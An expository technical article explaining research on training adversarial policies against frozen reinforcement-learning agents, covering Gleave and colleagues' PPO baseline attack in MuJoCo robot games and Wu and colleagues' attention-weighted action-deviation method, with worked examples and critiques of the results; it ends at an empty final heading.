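# Training Adversarial Opponents Against Fixed Reinforcement Learning Agents

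## The attack problem and the first method, PPO on a win-or-lose reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward, and over millions of repetitions shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Developers often train this network once and then deploy it frozen, with no further learning. A frozen agent that performs well on average may still fail badly in particular situations, and attacks on reinforcement learning agents are searches for those situations.

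From 2017 on, several research groups showed that small changes to the images an agent receives can mislead it. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can seldom make such changes. A pedestrian can change a self-driving car's camera image by stepping into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot rewrite other traders' orders. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used these examples to argue for a more physically realistic attack, in which the attacker controls only another participant in the same environment.

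The *victim* is the trained agent under attack. The *adversary* is the agent that the attacker controls and trains, and the rule it learns for choosing actions is an *adversarial policy*. The adversary can affect the victim only through their shared environment, by moving its own body in ways that the victim observes and reacts to. Gleave and colleagues used a simple training method. The adversary played many games against the victim, received a reward for winning, and was improved with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This method is called the *baseline attack* because later researchers changed nearly every part of it and compared their results with it.

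### From a two-player game to a one-player problem

A *Markov game* is a model of several agents acting in one environment, each with its own actions and rewards. For an adversary $\alpha$ and a victim $\nu$ it consists of

$$M=(S,\,(A_\alpha,A_\nu),\,T,\,(R_\alpha,R_\nu)).$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the players' sets of actions, and $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ are their reward functions. The transition function $T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the players choose $a_\alpha$ and $a_\nu$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and actions. In a *zero-sum* game one player's gain is the other's loss, so $R_\alpha=-R_\nu$, while a *general-sum* game doesn't have this restriction.

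Now suppose that the victim's policy $\pi_\nu(a_\nu\mid s)$, the probability with which it takes each action in each state, stays fixed. At every time step the adversary picks $a_\alpha$, the victim draws $a_\nu$ from $\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$, and the simulator draws the next state from $T$. The adversary has no influence over the victim's draw except through the state, so for the adversary the victim's draw and the simulator's draw merge into a single random event:

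$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_\nu\in A_\nu}\pi_\nu(a_\nu\mid s)\;T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu).$$

(If the actions are continuous, an integral replaces the sum.) The same averaging turns $R_\alpha$ into a reward that depends only on the state and the adversary's action. The adversary therefore faces a *Markov decision process*, the ordinary one-player problem of reinforcement learning, whose transitions incorporate the victim's policy.

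In an invented example, a runner swerves left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. If the blocker leans left, the runner falls half the time after swerving left and never after swerving right. The chance of a fall when the blocker leans left is then $0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0=0.4$. The blocker can estimate this chance without knowing the 0.8 or the 0.5, by leaning left many times and counting the falls.

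Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, state the reduction as a proposition: if one player's policy is fixed, the state transitions depend only on the other player's policy. Their proof writes the victim's action probability as a constant, which is too strong if read literally because the probability varies from state to state. But in any given state it stays fixed while the attacker trains, which is enough for the conclusion to hold.

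The adversary's task is to find the policy that maximises its expected discounted reward $\sum_t\gamma^t R_\alpha$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. An exact solution would be a *best response*, the policy that scores highest against this one opponent. The attacker cannot simply calculate it, because even an attacker who has the simulator's source code, and so knows $T$, does not know $\pi_\nu$ and therefore does not know $T_\alpha$. Gleave and colleagues gave the adversary only *black-box* access, meaning it could play against the victim any number of times but could not read the network's weights or internal values. The attacker therefore has to learn from play, which makes the attack a reinforcement learning problem.

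All of this assumes that the victim is frozen. If the victim kept learning, $T_\alpha$ would change while the adversary trained. Gleave and colleagues justify the assumption by citing safety-critical systems, where standard practice is to validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Wu, Guo and colleagues, argues that the developer of an online game cannot withdraw and retrain its game-playing agent after every match. Both arguments justify the assumption for an attack that succeeds quickly, but not for one that has to work for months against a developer who is collecting the lost games and could retrain on them.

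A victim with memory complicates the picture. Some victims use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries an internal vector $h_t$ from one time step to the next:

$$a_{\nu,t}\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid o_{\nu,t},h_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=f(o_{\nu,t},h_t),$$

where $o_{\nu,t}$ is the victim's observation. Two moments that look identical in the simulator can now lead to different behaviour, because the victim arrived at them by different routes. The reduction still works if the state becomes the pair $(s,h)$, but a black-box attacker cannot see $h$. The adversary then faces a *partially observed* problem. Its own earlier movements helped to shape $h$, through what the victim observed, and yet it cannot read the result. The formula in Gleave and colleagues' paper, with $\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$, strictly fits only a victim without memory, whereas most of the victims they attacked had LSTMs.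 PPO runs all the same. What goes missing is the guarantee that a policy which looks only at the present moment can be a best response.

### Policy, value, advantage and clipping

PPO adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a policy network $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. Three quantities tell it in which direction. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its current policy. The *action-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. The *advantage* is the difference,

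$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

or how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. Suppose a win pays $+1$, a loss $-1$, and the adversary wins 40% of games from some position, so that $V=-0.2$ if we ignore discounting. If rolling to the left raises its chances to 55%, then $Q=0.1$ and the advantage of rolling left is $0.3$. Training should make that roll more likely.

Nobody hands the algorithm the true values. PPO trains a second network to estimate $V$ and computes advantages from recorded play. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the one-step surprise

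$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

which is positive when a step turned out better than the value network predicted. The advantage estimate adds up present and later surprises with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

When the only reward is a win or a loss at the end of the game, every $r_t$ before the last is zero, so each earlier $\delta_t$ in this sum measures only a change in the value network's forecast of the result. With the settings that Gleave and colleagues used, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, the last $\delta_t$ has a weight of about 0.05 in the sum for an action fifty steps earlier. Early moves therefore get most of their credit through the value network, which has to be trained on some wins before its forecasts are useful.

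With advantages in hand, a simple method would raise the probability of every good action and lower that of every bad one, as far as the data seem to allow. The trouble is that the data come from the old policy. After a large change they no longer describe the agent that is acting. PPO therefore keeps track of how far each update has moved. Let $p_t^{\text{old}}$ be the probability that the old policy gave to the action recorded at step $t$, and $p_t^{\text{new}}$ the probability that the updated policy gives to it. Their ratio is $\rho_t=p_t^{\text{new}}/p_t^{\text{old}}$, which equals 1 before the update begins. PPO maximises the average, over all recorded steps, of

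$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \bar\rho_t\hat A_t\big),$$

where $\bar\rho_t$ is the clipped ratio: any value above $1+\epsilon$ becomes $1+\epsilon$, and any value below $1-\epsilon$ becomes $1-\epsilon$. A usual choice is $\epsilon=0.2$. Let the old policy take some action with probability 0.10:

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped product | Clipped product | Value in the objective |
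|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| +2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| −2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

For the good action, the objective stops rising at 2.4, when the probability reaches 0.12. Raising the probability further to 0.15 adds nothing, so the gradient for that action is zero. For the bad action, the objective stops rising once the probability has dropped to 0.08. But if an update has made a bad action *more* likely, the minimum keeps the full loss of −3.0, and the gradient pushes the probability back down. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes clipping as removing an incentive to leave the old policy. Clipping doesn't strictly bound the probabilities, because all actions share one set of weights and an update that improves one action can push another past the limit.

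Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping or any penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random, because its performance collapsed on one task.

PPO improves an agent in any environment that supplies rewards. After the reduction, the victim is part of the environment, so the objective has no separate term for an opponent.

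### The four robot games

The victims and the games come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017). In each game, two simulated robots compete in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robots are either humanoids, which have 17 motorised joints and fall over easily, or four-legged "ants" with 8 motorised joints. Each player observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The opponent's joint positions are the part of the victim's input that an adversary can manipulate.

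| Game | Victim | Adversary | How each side wins | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner (no memory) | Blocker | The runner wins by reaching the finish line; otherwise the blocker wins | None |
| Kick and Defend | Kicker (LSTM) | Goalkeeper | The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts; otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided it stays within 3 units of the goal | The goalkeeper leaves its area |
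| Sumo Humans | Either humanoid wrestler (LSTM) | The other wrestler | A player wins by still standing after its opponent has fallen | Time runs out |
| Sumo Ants | Either ant wrestler (LSTM) | The other wrestler | As in Sumo Humans | As in Sumo Humans |

These rules follow Gleave and colleagues, except that the description of the goalkeeper's draw comes from Guo and colleagues. In Bansal and colleagues' original sumo rules, a wrestler could also win by pushing its opponent out of the ring, and a fall without any contact between the players counted as a draw. Guo and colleagues kept the no-contact rule, but Gleave and colleagues dropped it so that an adversary could win by making the victim fall without contact.

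The original rewards are not quite zero-sum either, although the literature often treats the games as zero-sum. The winner generally received +1000 and the loser −1000, but both players received −1000 for a draw in sumo. If a blocker stopped the runner but ended up on the ground, the blocker received 0 and the runner still received −1000. The goalkeeper could earn two bonuses of 500, one for touching the ball and one for finishing on its feet, because Bansal and colleagues wanted its behaviour to look realistic.

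### The attack by Gleave and colleagues

Bansal and colleagues trained the victims by *self-play*, in which agents improve by competing against copies of themselves or partners that learn alongside them. Training against the newest version of the opponent went badly because one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered, so they drew opponents at random from older versions. The victims trained this way for 680 to 1360 million time steps. Bansal and colleagues already found that, after very long training, policies overfitted to the opponents they had met and did poorly against opponents from a different random start. They also found that a humanoid wrestler trained in a pool of three policies beat one trained alone.

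Self-play is appealing in theory because in a zero-sum game it aims at a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) notes that a victim that played its part of such an equilibrium would give an adversary nothing to exploit. But self-play may not converge, and a good record against ordinary opponents doesn't show that it has. An adversary can test this, because its win rate is a lower bound on the victim's *exploitability*, or how badly the victim does against its worst possible opponent. A failed attack proves much less, since a better search might have succeeded.

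The attack took little compute. Each adversary started from a random network and trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. It collected 16,384 steps at a time from eight parallel games and made four passes over each batch, for roughly 1,220 rounds of updates. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary's only reward came at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. For each victim, Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries from different random seeds, kept the best and counted its wins over 1,000 games.

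In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, while the normal blocker, trained by self-play together with the victim, won 47%. To people's surprise, the adversary won without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and stayed there, and the runner fell over without any contact, despite having an open path to the finish line. The adversary in Kick and Defend also never stood up, yet it beat most of the kickers.

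The adversary won because of its particular behavior, not just because the runner had never met an opponent lying on the floor. Gleave and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar opponent would do as well, using one that moved at random and one that exerted no force. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. In Kick and Defend they won between 30% and 50%, because the kicker misses an open goal fairly often. Adversarial win rates in that game are therefore less impressive than they would be if the baseline were zero.

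To test whether the attack worked through what the victim observed, the researchers built a *masked victim*. It was the same runner with the same weights, but its view of the opponent's joints was replaced by constant values typical of the start of a game. As expected, masking hurt the runner against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But it helped the runner against the adversary.

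| Blocker | Blocker's wins against the normal runner | Blocker's wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (self-play) | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A runner that could not see the adversary won 99% of the time, so the adversary's contorted body was beating the victim through its effect on the victim's policy network, not by physically blocking it. The table also shows that the players have no single ranking by strength, because which runner is better depends on the blocker. Self-play works best when a player that beats stronger opponents also beats weaker ones, and that assumption fails here. Gleave suggests that this may be why the self-play victims were vulnerable.

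The masking result is the strongest evidence in the paper. It is clearest in You Shall Not Pass, though Gleave and colleagues report the same tendency in the other games. The You Shall Not Pass result also concerns only one runner, because Bansal and colleagues released a single trained pair for that game, compared with three or four agents for each of the others. The 86% win rate comes from the best of five adversaries against that one victim, and later reruns of the attack produced lower win rates.

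The attack worked less well in the two sumo games. Dropping to the floor had worked elsewhere, but in Sumo Humans it loses the game at once. The adversary instead learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary self-play opponents did. In Sumo Ants, the adversary performed poorly throughout.

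Gleave and colleagues attribute the failure with the ants to dimensionality. An adversary controls 15 numbers in the victim's observation when both are ants and 24 when both are humanoids, and image classifiers also seem easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence is thin because the two bodies differ in much more than their number of joints. Bansal and colleagues had noted that an ant moving at random is still a decent opponent in a small arena, while a humanoid moving at random falls within a few steps. The attack may have failed because an ant is hard to knock off balance, by confusion or any other means.

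The researchers also retrained a victim against its adversary, but repeating the attack then found a new weakness. The method is still used for testing. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a PPO "exploiter" to convergence against a frozen fighter in the fighting game Street Fighter, then using the exploiter's success rate to estimate how exploitable the fighter is. Fighters trained in two-player competition were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but none of the training methods reliably produced a fighter without exploitable weaknesses.

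### What the method leaves unused

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the victim's observations, actions and rewards among the things the baseline attack does not need. An attacker often has some of this useful information anyway, but the baseline attack does not use it.

PPO raises the adversary's reward, which in a zero-sum game is the same as lowering the victim's. Guo and colleagues object that few real games are zero-sum. Draws may punish both sides, and many games give intermediate rewards, such as for gathering resources or moving sensibly, that one player can earn without reducing the other's reward. An adversary can then earn a high reward without doing the victim much harm. Even in the robot games, the baseline reward scores a draw as a loss, so an adversary that cannot win in Sumo Ants has no reason to prefer a draw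 to a loss, although a draw would keep the victim from winning.

Rewarding the adversary when the victim loses does not work in every game. If the victim depends on the other player's cooperation, the adversary can make it fail by refusing to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows this in STORM, a game in which the players collect coins. The adversary learned to collect none, and every victim scored zero however well it had been trained, so the result gives no information about the victim. Gleave and colleagues studied only competitive games for much the same reason, noting that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task such as driving.

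The baseline also ignores the victim's visible behavior. The reduction folds the victim's actions into $T_\alpha$, so the adversary learns about them only through their consequences. Wu and colleagues complain that PPO was not designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. This seems half right to me, because a best response to a frozen victim exploits its weaknesses by definition, and PPO does search for a best response. But PPO has no indication of where to look for those weaknesses. An attacker who can watch the runner stagger learns that a posture was promising even if the runner goes on to win, while the baseline adversary receives only the reward for losing.

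That becomes serious when wins are rare. If every game in a batch ends in defeat, the value network comes to predict defeat everywhere, the advantages shrink towards zero, and the update contains no information about what a win would require. Bansal and colleagues met the same difficulty when they trained the victims, since a humanoid that cannot yet stand almost never wins by accident. Their solution was to pay a second, step-by-step reward $s_t$ for basic skills such as standing and walking, and to fade it out:

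$$r_t=\alpha_t s_t+(1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb I[t=T]\,R,$$

where $R$ is the reward for the result, $T$ is the last time step, and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0. The supplement was active for only about 10–15% of training. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversaries no such help, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be, because nobody knows in advance which basic skill an adversarial policy needs; standing up, for one, turned out to be unnecessary. They also set PPO's optional bonus for varied behaviour to zero. An adversary in You Shall Not Pass, where random movement wins less than one game in a hundred, had to come upon its first victories through the random noise in its own actions.

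## Pushing the victim into different actions when it attends to the adversary

An attacker can observe how the victim acts at each time step, even when the adversary loses every game. In an attack published in 2021, Wu and colleagues kept PPO and the win-or-lose reward, and added a term that rewards the adversary for changing what the victim does next. The adversary can then learn something from the games it loses.

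A more informative reward function might have served the same purpose, but a good one depends on the rules of each game, and Wu and colleagues wanted a method for two-player games in general. They reason that a victim trained through self-play for long enough against capable opponents should take the best action, or close to it, in each situation. If the adversary can make the victim act differently in almost the same situation, the new action should be worse. For example, a victim playing Pong moves its paddle up to meet a rising ball. If a slight shift of the opponent's paddle makes the victim move down instead, while the ball keeps its course, the victim will probably miss.

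The adversary influences the victim more at some moments than at others. Wu and colleagues measured how strongly a Pong victim's actions depended on each of the 13 numbers it observes, four of which describe the adversary, and found that this dependence changed during play. They therefore gave the added term more weight when the victim's action depends heavily on the numbers that describe the adversary. They call this dependence the victim's *attention*, although the victim's network has no special component for it.

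### The action-deviation loss

Take one time step $t$ from a recorded game. The victim observed $o_{\nu,t}$ and took action $a_{\nu,t}$, while the adversary took action $a_{\alpha,t}$. One step later the victim observed $o_{\nu,t+1}$ and took action $a_{\nu,t+1}$. Now imagine that the adversary had instead taken $\hat a_{\alpha,t}$, the action that its updated policy would choose. The victim would have observed something slightly different, $\hat o_{\nu,t+1}$, and might have responded with a different action, $\hat a_{\nu,t+1}$. The added term compares the two versions:

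$$L_{ad}=\lVert \hat a_{\nu,t+1}-a_{\nu,t+1}\rVert_1-\lVert \hat o_{\nu,t+1}-o_{\nu,t+1}\rVert_1.$$

The $l_1$ norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$, adds up the absolute differences over all the numbers in a list. Training maximises $L_{ad}$, so it favours a large change in the victim's action and a small change in its observation. If the victim's action changes from $(0.5,\,0.1)$ to $(-0.1,\,0.1)$, the first term is 0.6. If its observation changes by 0.2 in total, $L_{ad}=0.4$. If the adversary had to change the observation by 0.6 to get the same result, $L_{ad}$ would be zero.

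The penalty on the observation follows from the assumption about good play. If the situation has really changed, a different action may be correct, so a changed action suggests a mistake only when the situation is nearly the same. Attacks on image classifiers similarly look for a small change to a picture that produces a large change in the classifier's answer.

The penalty compares each new action with games that the adversary played in the current round of training, so in the next round the comparison starts from the behaviour it has just learned. Over many rounds, small changes can add up to a posture that no ordinary player would adopt. The penalty therefore does not guarantee that the adversary looks normal, although Wu and colleagues describe its changes to the scene as imperceptible. In the conference talk *Ruling StarCraft Game Spitefully*, Xing, Guo and colleagues, whose team overlaps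 with Wu's, presented the deviation idea alongside a term that lowers the victim's reward, and described the resulting behaviour in You Shall Not Pass as weird.

### Standing in for the victim and the simulator

The attacker has recordings of what happened, but $L_{ad}$ also needs what would have happened. Wu and colleagues train two neural networks to supply it. The *transition model* $H$ predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions. The *victim model* $F$ predicts the victim's action from its observation. Chaining them gives

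$$\hat o_{\nu,t+1}=H(o_{\nu,t},a_{\nu,t},\hat a_{\alpha,t}),\qquad \hat a_{\nu,t+1}=F(\hat o_{\nu,t+1}).$$

With $H$ and $F$ in place of the simulator and the victim, the attacker can differentiate through the whole chain, from the adversary's network weights to its action, then to the victim's observation and the victim's action. The gradient of $L_{ad}$ then gives the direction in which to adjust those weights. Plain PPO can try an action and record the result, but it cannot calculate how a small change in the adversary's action would alter the victim's response.

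Both networks learn from recorded play. For $F$, the training loss is

$$\big\lVert\,(\lvert F(o_{\nu,t})-a_{\nu,t}\rvert-\varepsilon_a)^+\,\big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $(x)^+$ replaces negative values with zero and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ sums the squares. With a tolerance $\varepsilon_a=0.05$, an error of 0.04 in one component of the action costs nothing, while an error of 0.15 costs $0.10^2=0.01$. The loss for $H$ has the same form. It approximates the $l_\infty$ norm, which is the largest single error, and so concentrates training on the worst predictions.

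The models are rough, partly because $F$ returns a single action while the real victim samples its action from a distribution. Wu and colleagues accept this to save computation and acknowledge that it may introduce a bias. Part of any measured deviation therefore comes from randomness in the victim's recorded action or from prediction error, rather than from the adversary.

Predicting the victim's next observation is harder in You Shall Not Pass than in Pong. The transition model $H$ has to predict all 380 numbers in the runner's next observation, with only 40 units in its first hidden layer. The tolerance on each number is 1, compared with 0.01 in Pong. Depending on the scale of the observations, the errors in $H$ could be larger than the small changes that the penalty is supposed to detect. Wu and colleagues report no separate accuracy figures for $H$, so the attack's win rate is the only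 evidence that $H$ is accurate enough.

Another difficulty is that the training data keep changing. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) point out in *Imitating Opponent to Win* that ordinary imitation learning uses a fixed set of demonstrations, whereas here the adversary's own policy determines which situations the victim gets into. Wu and colleagues update $H$ and $F$ in every round, but they still use models fitted to the old adversary's games to predict the effects of the new adversary's actions. They argue that PPO's small updates keep the two policies close enough. This seems reasonable for most rounds, although clipping doesn't guarantee that the policies stay close.

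### Measuring the victim's attention

Wu and colleagues use *gradient saliency* to decide how much weight $L_{ad}$ should get at a particular moment. This technique explains a neural network by measuring how much its output would change if each input changed slightly. Inputs with large gradients have the most influence at that moment. The attacker cannot read the victim's network, so the calculation uses $F$. It has four steps.

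1. Compute the gradient of each component of $F$'s action with respect to each number in the observation $o_{\nu,t}$.
2. For each observed number, add up its gradients over all the components of the action. After normalisation, this gives a list of importance scores $\tilde g_t$, one for each observed number.
3. Multiply the scores by a mask $M$, which is 1 for the numbers that describe the adversary and 0 for everything else, such as the ball or the victim's own body.
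4. Multiply the observation by the masked scores, feed the result to $F$, and compare the action with the one $F$ gives for the full observation.

In symbols, with $\odot$ for element-by-element multiplication,

$$I_t=\big\lVert F(o_{\nu,t})-F\big(o_{\nu,t}\odot(\tilde g_t\odot M)\big)\big\rVert_\infty,\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{1+I_t}.$$

The weight $w_t$ is large when $I_t$ is small because the mask removes everything except the adversary. If $F$ still gives nearly the same action, the information about the adversary was enough to determine that action, so $I_t$ is small and attention to the adversary is high. If the action changes a lot, the victim was relying on something the mask removed, so $I_t$ is large and attention to the adversary is low.

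In each of two invented moments in a game of Pong, the predicted action has two components and the adversary could achieve a deviation of $L_{ad}=0.4$.

| Moment | Action from the full observation | Action from the adversary's features only | $I_t$ | $w_t$ | Weighted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adversary is about to hit the ball | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| The ball is almost at the victim's paddle | (0.8, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

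The same deviation counts for almost twice as much at the first moment as at the second. Training therefore focuses more on disturbing the victim while it is reacting to the adversary than while it is reacting to the ball. Wu and colleagues also normalise the weights to between 0 and 1. The formula already gives values in that range, so the normalisation presumably spreads them further apart, and the difference between the two moments could be greater than the table shows.

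The measure can be wrong because setting most of the observation to zero produces an input that never occurs in a real game, and $F$'s output for it may be arbitrary. If the adversary's features have little influence, $F$ will return roughly the action it gives for an all-zero input. If the victim's real action happens to be similar, $I_t$ will be small and the weight high, even though the adversary has little influence on the victim. Summing the gradients can also hide influence. If increasing one observed value raises one joint's action and lowers another's by the same amount, the two gradients cancel and that value's score is zero.

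### One round of training

The complete algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Play a batch of games between the current adversary and the frozen victim, recording observations, actions and rewards.
2. Estimate the adversary's advantages with its value network, as in PPO.
3. Update $H$ and $F$ on the new recordings.
4. Calculate the attention weight $w_t$ for each recorded time step.
5. Update the adversary's policy to maximise the average of $L_{PPO}+w_tL_{ad}$, where $L_{PPO}$ is PPO's clipped objective.
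6. Update the adversary's value network.

The attacker therefore trains four networks at once: the adversary's policy, its value function, $H$ and $F$. The added term influences the search, but the PPO term still trains the adversary to win. If a deviation makes the victim win more often, the advantages will discourage it.

The deviation term stays in place throughout training, unlike the reward for standing and walking that Bansal and colleagues faded out. Its weight depends only on the victim's attention. The final adversary is therefore trained both to win and to change the victim's actions, so it may give up some wins for larger deviations. An obvious variant would fade out the deviation term after the early part of training, but Wu and colleagues do not report trying this.

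### Results in You Shall Not Pass and Roboschool Pong

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on two games, You Shall Not Pass and Roboschool Pong. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim was the same runner that Gleave and colleagues had attacked. Roboschool Pong is a simulated version of table tennis. A player wins the round if its opponent misses the ball or breaks a rule, for example by hitting the ball twice in a row. If time runs out, the round is a tie. Each player observes both paddles and the position and velocity of the ball, and its action sets the direction and speed of its own paddle. Wu and colleagues trained the Pong victim themselves, using PPO and self-play.

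They ran both the baseline attack and their own from eight initial states, for 20 million time steps in You Shall Not Pass and 4 million in Pong. The win rates in this table are averages over those runs.

| Measure | Baseline attack | With the weighted deviation term |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's win rate, You Shall Not Pass | Just above 50% | About 60% |
| Steps to reach 50%, You Shall Not Pass | About 20 million | About 11 million |
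| Adversary's win rate, Roboschool Pong | About 90% | About 100% |
| Steps to reach 50%, Roboschool Pong | 1.3 million | 1.0 million |

The new method's results also varied less from run to run, which helps an attacker who can do only a few runs.

In You Shall Not Pass, the reduction in training steps is probably smaller than it looks. The baseline's win rate levels off just above 50%, so it reaches 50% only near the end of training. A method with a slightly higher final win rate would reach 50% much earlier, even if its adversary learned no faster. In Pong, where both methods go well past 50%, the reduction is 0.3 million steps, or a little under a quarter.

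The baseline also did much worse here than the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported against the same runner. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of initial states. Some gap is expected because the 86% is the result for the best of five adversaries, while Wu and colleagues averaged eight runs. The rerun baseline also looks weak as an attack, since an ordinary self-play blocker already wins 47% of games against this runner. The 60% figure is evidence that the new term raises the average result under Wu and colleagues' conditions. A real attacker would keep the best adversary from several runs, however, and the figure does not show that Wu and colleagues' best adversary is stronger than the one Gleave and colleagues found.

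The Pong result is harder to interpret because an adversary can win at Pong by playing well, not only by confusing its opponent. The baseline won about 90% of games without any deviation term, so the victim may have been a mediocre player. Wu and colleagues do not report a test with a masked victim, which could have distinguished between the two explanations.

The adversaries' failure to win in Sumo Ants is another reason for caution. Gleave and colleagues and Xing and colleagues both attribute it to the small number of dimensions in the victim's observation. But in Pong the adversary controls only four of the victim's inputs, compared with 15 in Sumo Ants, and it wins nearly every game. If their explanation is right, most of the wins in Pong probably come from good play rather than from disturbing the victim.

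### Which parts of the method matter

Wu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones it needed. These are the results for You Shall Not Pass:

| Version of the attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method, with any of three saliency techniques | About 60% |
| Constant weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.08 | About 50% |
| Random importance scores | About 40% |
| $l_1$ norm throughout | Slightly below the full method |
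| $l_2$ norm throughout | Below the baseline |
| The victim's real network in place of $F$ | About the same as the full method |

The constant weights did no better than the baseline. Wu and colleagues conclude that no single value suits all the situations that come up as the adversary changes. But the constants they tried were very small. Before normalisation, the attention formula gives a weight of at least 0.5 whenever $I_t$ is 1 or less, more than six times the largest constant. The full method may have done better because its average weight was larger, not because it raised the weight at the right moments. A constant weight of around 0.7 would have been a better comparison.

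The random scores are stronger evidence that timing matters. They go through the same formula, so they probably produce weights of a similar size, but the weights no longer follow the victim's attention. With random scores, the win rate fell to about 40%, which is worse than leaving out the deviation term. Strong pressure to change the victim's actions therefore seems to do harm when it comes at the wrong moments. The choice of saliency technique made almost no difference. Plain gradients did as well as integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two more elaborate methods that average gradients over several modified inputs.

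The norm mattered more than one might expect. The $l_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences, and it gives relatively little weight to small changes spread over many numbers. Suppose that every number in the victim's observation changes by 0.01 and every component of its action by 0.1:

| Game | Observed numbers | Action components | $L_{ad}$ with the $l_1$ norm | $L_{ad}$ with the $l_2$ norm |
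|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 380 | 17 | 1.7 − 3.8 = −2.1 | 0.41 − 0.19 = 0.22 |
| Roboschool Pong | 13 | 2 | 0.20 − 0.13 = 0.07 | 0.14 − 0.04 = 0.10 |

In You Shall Not Pass, the humanoid game, the $l_1$ norm discourages this change and the $l_2$ norm rewards it. In Pong, the two norms agree. This fits the experiments, in which the $l_2$ norm did badly in You Shall Not Pass but matched the full method in Pong. Wu and colleagues also attribute the poor result to the number of dimensions, arguing that the $l_2$ norm penalises changes too weakly when there are many.

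The explanation may be incomplete, though. The $l_2$ version used that norm to fit $H$ and $F$ as well as in $L_{ad}$, so poorer models could have caused the damage. When Wu and colleagues made the observation penalty two, three or four times as strong in the full method, the win rate hardly changed. They did not try weakening or removing the penalty, so it is unclear whether the attack needs one.

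Replacing $F$ with the victim's real network did not improve results in either game. An attacker using this method therefore gains little from stealing the victim's weights, because a network trained on recorded play is enough. The test does not show that both learned models are accurate, since $H$ was still an approximation.

### What the attacker needs to see

The attack is still black-box, but it requires more than the baseline. To train $H$ and $F$, the attacker must record the victim's observation and exact action at every time step. Wu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because both players observe the same environment and each can see how the other moves.

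This is convincing for Pong, where the ball and paddle positions contain most of the relevant information and a paddle's movement reveals its action. It is less convincing for You Shall Not Pass, because the blocker does not observe the runner's joint velocities or contact forces, and an outside observer would have to infer the runner's 17 motor commands from how its body moves.

An attacker who can run a copy of the victim in a simulator can record all of this. But in the online games that Wu and colleagues have in mind, an opponent sees only what any player sees. They admit that the attack is harder if the attacker has to infer the missing information, but they do not test how much harder. In another 2021 paper, Guo and colleagues, many of them the same researchers, made the weaker assumption that the attacker knows the victim's rewards but cannot see its observations.

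Victims with memory would also be harder to model. $F$ predicts an action from the current observation alone, which suits the two victims that Wu and colleagues attacked because neither had memory. The LSTM victims in the other robot games can respond to the same observation with different actions, so $F$ would have to average over those actions unless the attacker built a victim model that takes the history of the game as input.

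### A different action need not be a worse one

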